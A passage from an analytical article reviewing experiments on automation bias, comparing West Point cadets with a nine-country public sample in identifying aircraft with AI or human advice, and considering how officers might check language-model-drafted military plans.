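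The researchers also scored each person's AI background by combining their experience with, familiarity with and knowledge of AI. People with the lowest scores were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice. Over-reliance was greater among people who knew a little about AI, and it leveled off among those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

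Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so their curve doesn't show how anyone would change after an AI course. People with more AI background may also differ in education, occupation or interest in the task. If individuals did follow the curve as they learned more about AI, a short course could do harm by moving a wary beginner to the point of greatest over-reliance.

The high end of the scale is also weaker evidence of expertise than its name suggests. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Knowledge made up only a fifth of the score, and experience and familiarity made up the rest, so people could score high by using AI products and following news about AI. A staff officer who uses GenAI.mil every day might also score high without knowing how the model fails.

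### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They recruited through a compulsory course in international relations, which offered a tiny bonus for taking part. Of 529 cadets, 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

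All participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice trials with clear images, no time limit and feedback. In the ten test trials that followed, they had ten or seven seconds to answer, and parts of the aircraft were obscured. Participants could see enough to work out the right answer in the five easier trials, but one feature was completely hidden in some of the harder ones.

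In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst after each first answer, then confirmed or changed that answer. The experimenters described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and had no chance to reconsider.

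These are the results for AI advice in the easier trials:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the recommendation was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion, or under-reliance. Cadets made less than half as many commission errors per trial, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had predicted that cadets would also show less under-reliance, but the difference there was not statistically significant.

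Cadets and the public responded differently to the description of the source. Across all trials with advice, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and trained, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still undergoing testing and training. The public's rates were almost identical (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good calibration. It would be in ordinary life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the recommendation was right.

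### The rates behind the percentages

The same paper also gives commission rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, about twice the rates in the table. The main reason is the denominator. The table divides by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made a commission error. Since the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, about half of the trials should have had wrong advice. Dividing by that half gives

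*cadets: 20 / 258 ≈ 7.8 percent; public: 143 / 796 ≈ 18.0 percent*

These are already close to the higher figures, which come from a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice. The regression adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI, and presumably leaves out people who did not answer all the relevant questions. Its 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. The higher rates are more useful for training because they estimate how often people who receive wrong advice follow it.

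The under-reliance figures have a more serious problem, because they probably include many people who already had the right answer. Someone who said "friendly", heard the AI say "friendly" and kept that answer would count as averse to algorithms. If half of the trials had correct advice, cadets did not switch in 229 of about 258, or 89 percent, and the public did not switch in 718 of about 796, or 90 percent. People are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often.

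The paper's table appears to include every easier trial with AI advice, although the paper describes the test as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Four of the nine conditions had AI advice. With five easier trials each, the 236 cadets should therefore have had about 524 trials with advice, and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The table has 516 and 1,592, which are close to these totals.

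Suppose, for illustration, that first answers were right 75 percent of the time for cadets and 65 percent for the public. Correct advice would have contradicted cadets in about 65 trials, and they switched in 29 of them, so their under-reliance would be about 55 percent. The public would have switched in 78 of about 279 such trials, for an under-reliance of 72 percent. Cadets would then have been better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. With other assumptions, the gap in under-reliance could shrink or disappear. The researchers could settle this by counting only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the first answer.

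The gap in commission errors would remain after the same correction. Wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right, and cadets were probably right more often, so they had more chances to be misled. With the invented accuracies above, cadets would have followed about 10 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, compared with 28 percent for the public.

### Whether military education explains the gap

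Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI, and its theme for that academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to learn to use them well.

The study can't separate the effect of this education from the traits of the cadets, whom West Point selected before teaching them anything about AI. All the cadets had also received military training, so the study could not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

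Skill at the task is a simpler explanation, because people who can recognize an aircraft's wing and tail can see when advice is wrong, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take it. In the practice trials, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, hardly better than chance, although they had clear images and unlimited time. Some of them may not have been trying very hard.

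Practice scores did not significantly predict commission errors in the regression, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Five practice trials are a crude measure of skill, since someone guessing has about a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right. Adjusting for the practice score therefore removes only part of any difference in skill.

The AI-background score, which averaged 0.41 for cadets and 0.25 for the public, did not predict errors either. The estimated effect was tiny, with higher scores linked to slightly more errors, so the result doesn't support the idea that AI education protected the cadets. It also doesn't refute the nine-country curve, because the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve that rises and then falls.

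The two surveys were also three years apart. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public in 2022, and the cadets answered in 2025, after ChatGPT had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Their first point is sound, but it concerns the task, not how people treat the AI's advice. By 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, which could have made both cadets and civilians more careful.

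A better test would give some sections of the West Point course a lesson on automated advice before the experiment and give the other sections the same lesson afterward. Both groups would then be cadets from the same academy and year, with similar skill at identifying aircraft. The researchers could also test new cadets on arrival and again a few years later, though some of any change could come from the other ways people mature at college.

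The aid's low accuracy limits how far the results apply to real systems. It was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing when there are two possible answers. Nobody told the participants this, but their best policy was to ignore the aid. Doing so would prevent commission errors without reducing their accuracy on average. Ignoring an aid that is right 95 percent of the time could cause many avoidable errors.

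The experiment also didn't measure omission errors. In the condition without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice from an aid had made them less careful. As with the NASA students, a good result on commission errors is no reason to assume that the cadets would also notice what an aid fails to report.

### What soldiers say about AI

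Kahn and colleagues also asked participants for their opinions of AI. They subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried than the public.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
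| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The regression included a trust score based on these and similar questions, and the score did not significantly predict commission errors. This result therefore doesn't support the explanation that the cadets made fewer errors because they were more doubtful that AI is more accurate (last row).

Earlier work on military attitudes is also weak evidence of behavior. Kahn and colleagues summarize two such studies, one of US cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow in 2024 and one by Lushenko in 2025. The 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems whose features vary. According to their summary, some military groups trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of how the services should use and oversee it. This could help a headquarters predict which tools officers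 will welcome, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they will check a draft late at night.

### Tests of officers using language models

None of the military studies described so far involved a language model. The AI advice at West Point was a sentence the experimenters had written. A direct test would give officers or intelligence analysts a language model's output with known errors, then count how many errors they accepted and how much correct material they rejected. No such published experiment appears to be well known, though the armed forces may have run some without releasing the results. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues described the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited and called their own study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

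Much of the work on language models and planning concerns the models or the software rather than their users. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design for software that generates courses of action and notes that language models could produce them quickly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports how three language models behaved in a simulated crisis and what legal and moral risks their choices raised. Its results illustrate mistakes that an officer might have to catch, but it did not test whether officers would catch them. The simulation also left out random events and uncertain information, which make real plans hard to judge. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, review how to test AI agents for command. Such tests are necessary,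 but they do not test the people who use the agents.

Other evidence, like the Air Force's sprint at Nellis, concerns speed and output. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed about 20 people to do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The figure doesn't show whether the work was equally good or how often users approved something wrong. The smaller staff could also make errors harder to catch, because 20 people can't check as much as 2,000 could.

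An experimenter could adapt the trial of AI-trained physicians by giving officers draft plans to judge and adding an untrained comparison group. The experimenter would need to plant omissions as well as false statements in the drafts.

### Aircraft and written plans

Checking one statement in a plan is somewhat like identifying an aircraft. An officer who reads that a bridge is open must choose between two answers in a limited time, with a recommendation from a machine. If he has the engineers' report beside him, he can check the statement against it, much as the cadets compared an aircraft with their guide. The West Point result gives some reason to think that future officers who know what to look for will reject a wrong answer when they can check it at once.

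Checking a whole plan is much less like the cadets' task. The cadets were told which three features to examine. An officer has to decide which facts matter, find them in documents that may disagree, and work out whether they fit together. The advice the cadets received also came without reasons, whereas a language model can write a page of argument for a bad route.

The cadets also had to answer before they saw the advice, a safeguard that helped people searching mammograms with computer marks. Officers who open the model's draft first have no earlier answer of their own to defend, so their commission rate could be well above the cadets' 8 percent, even if they are the same cadets a few years later.
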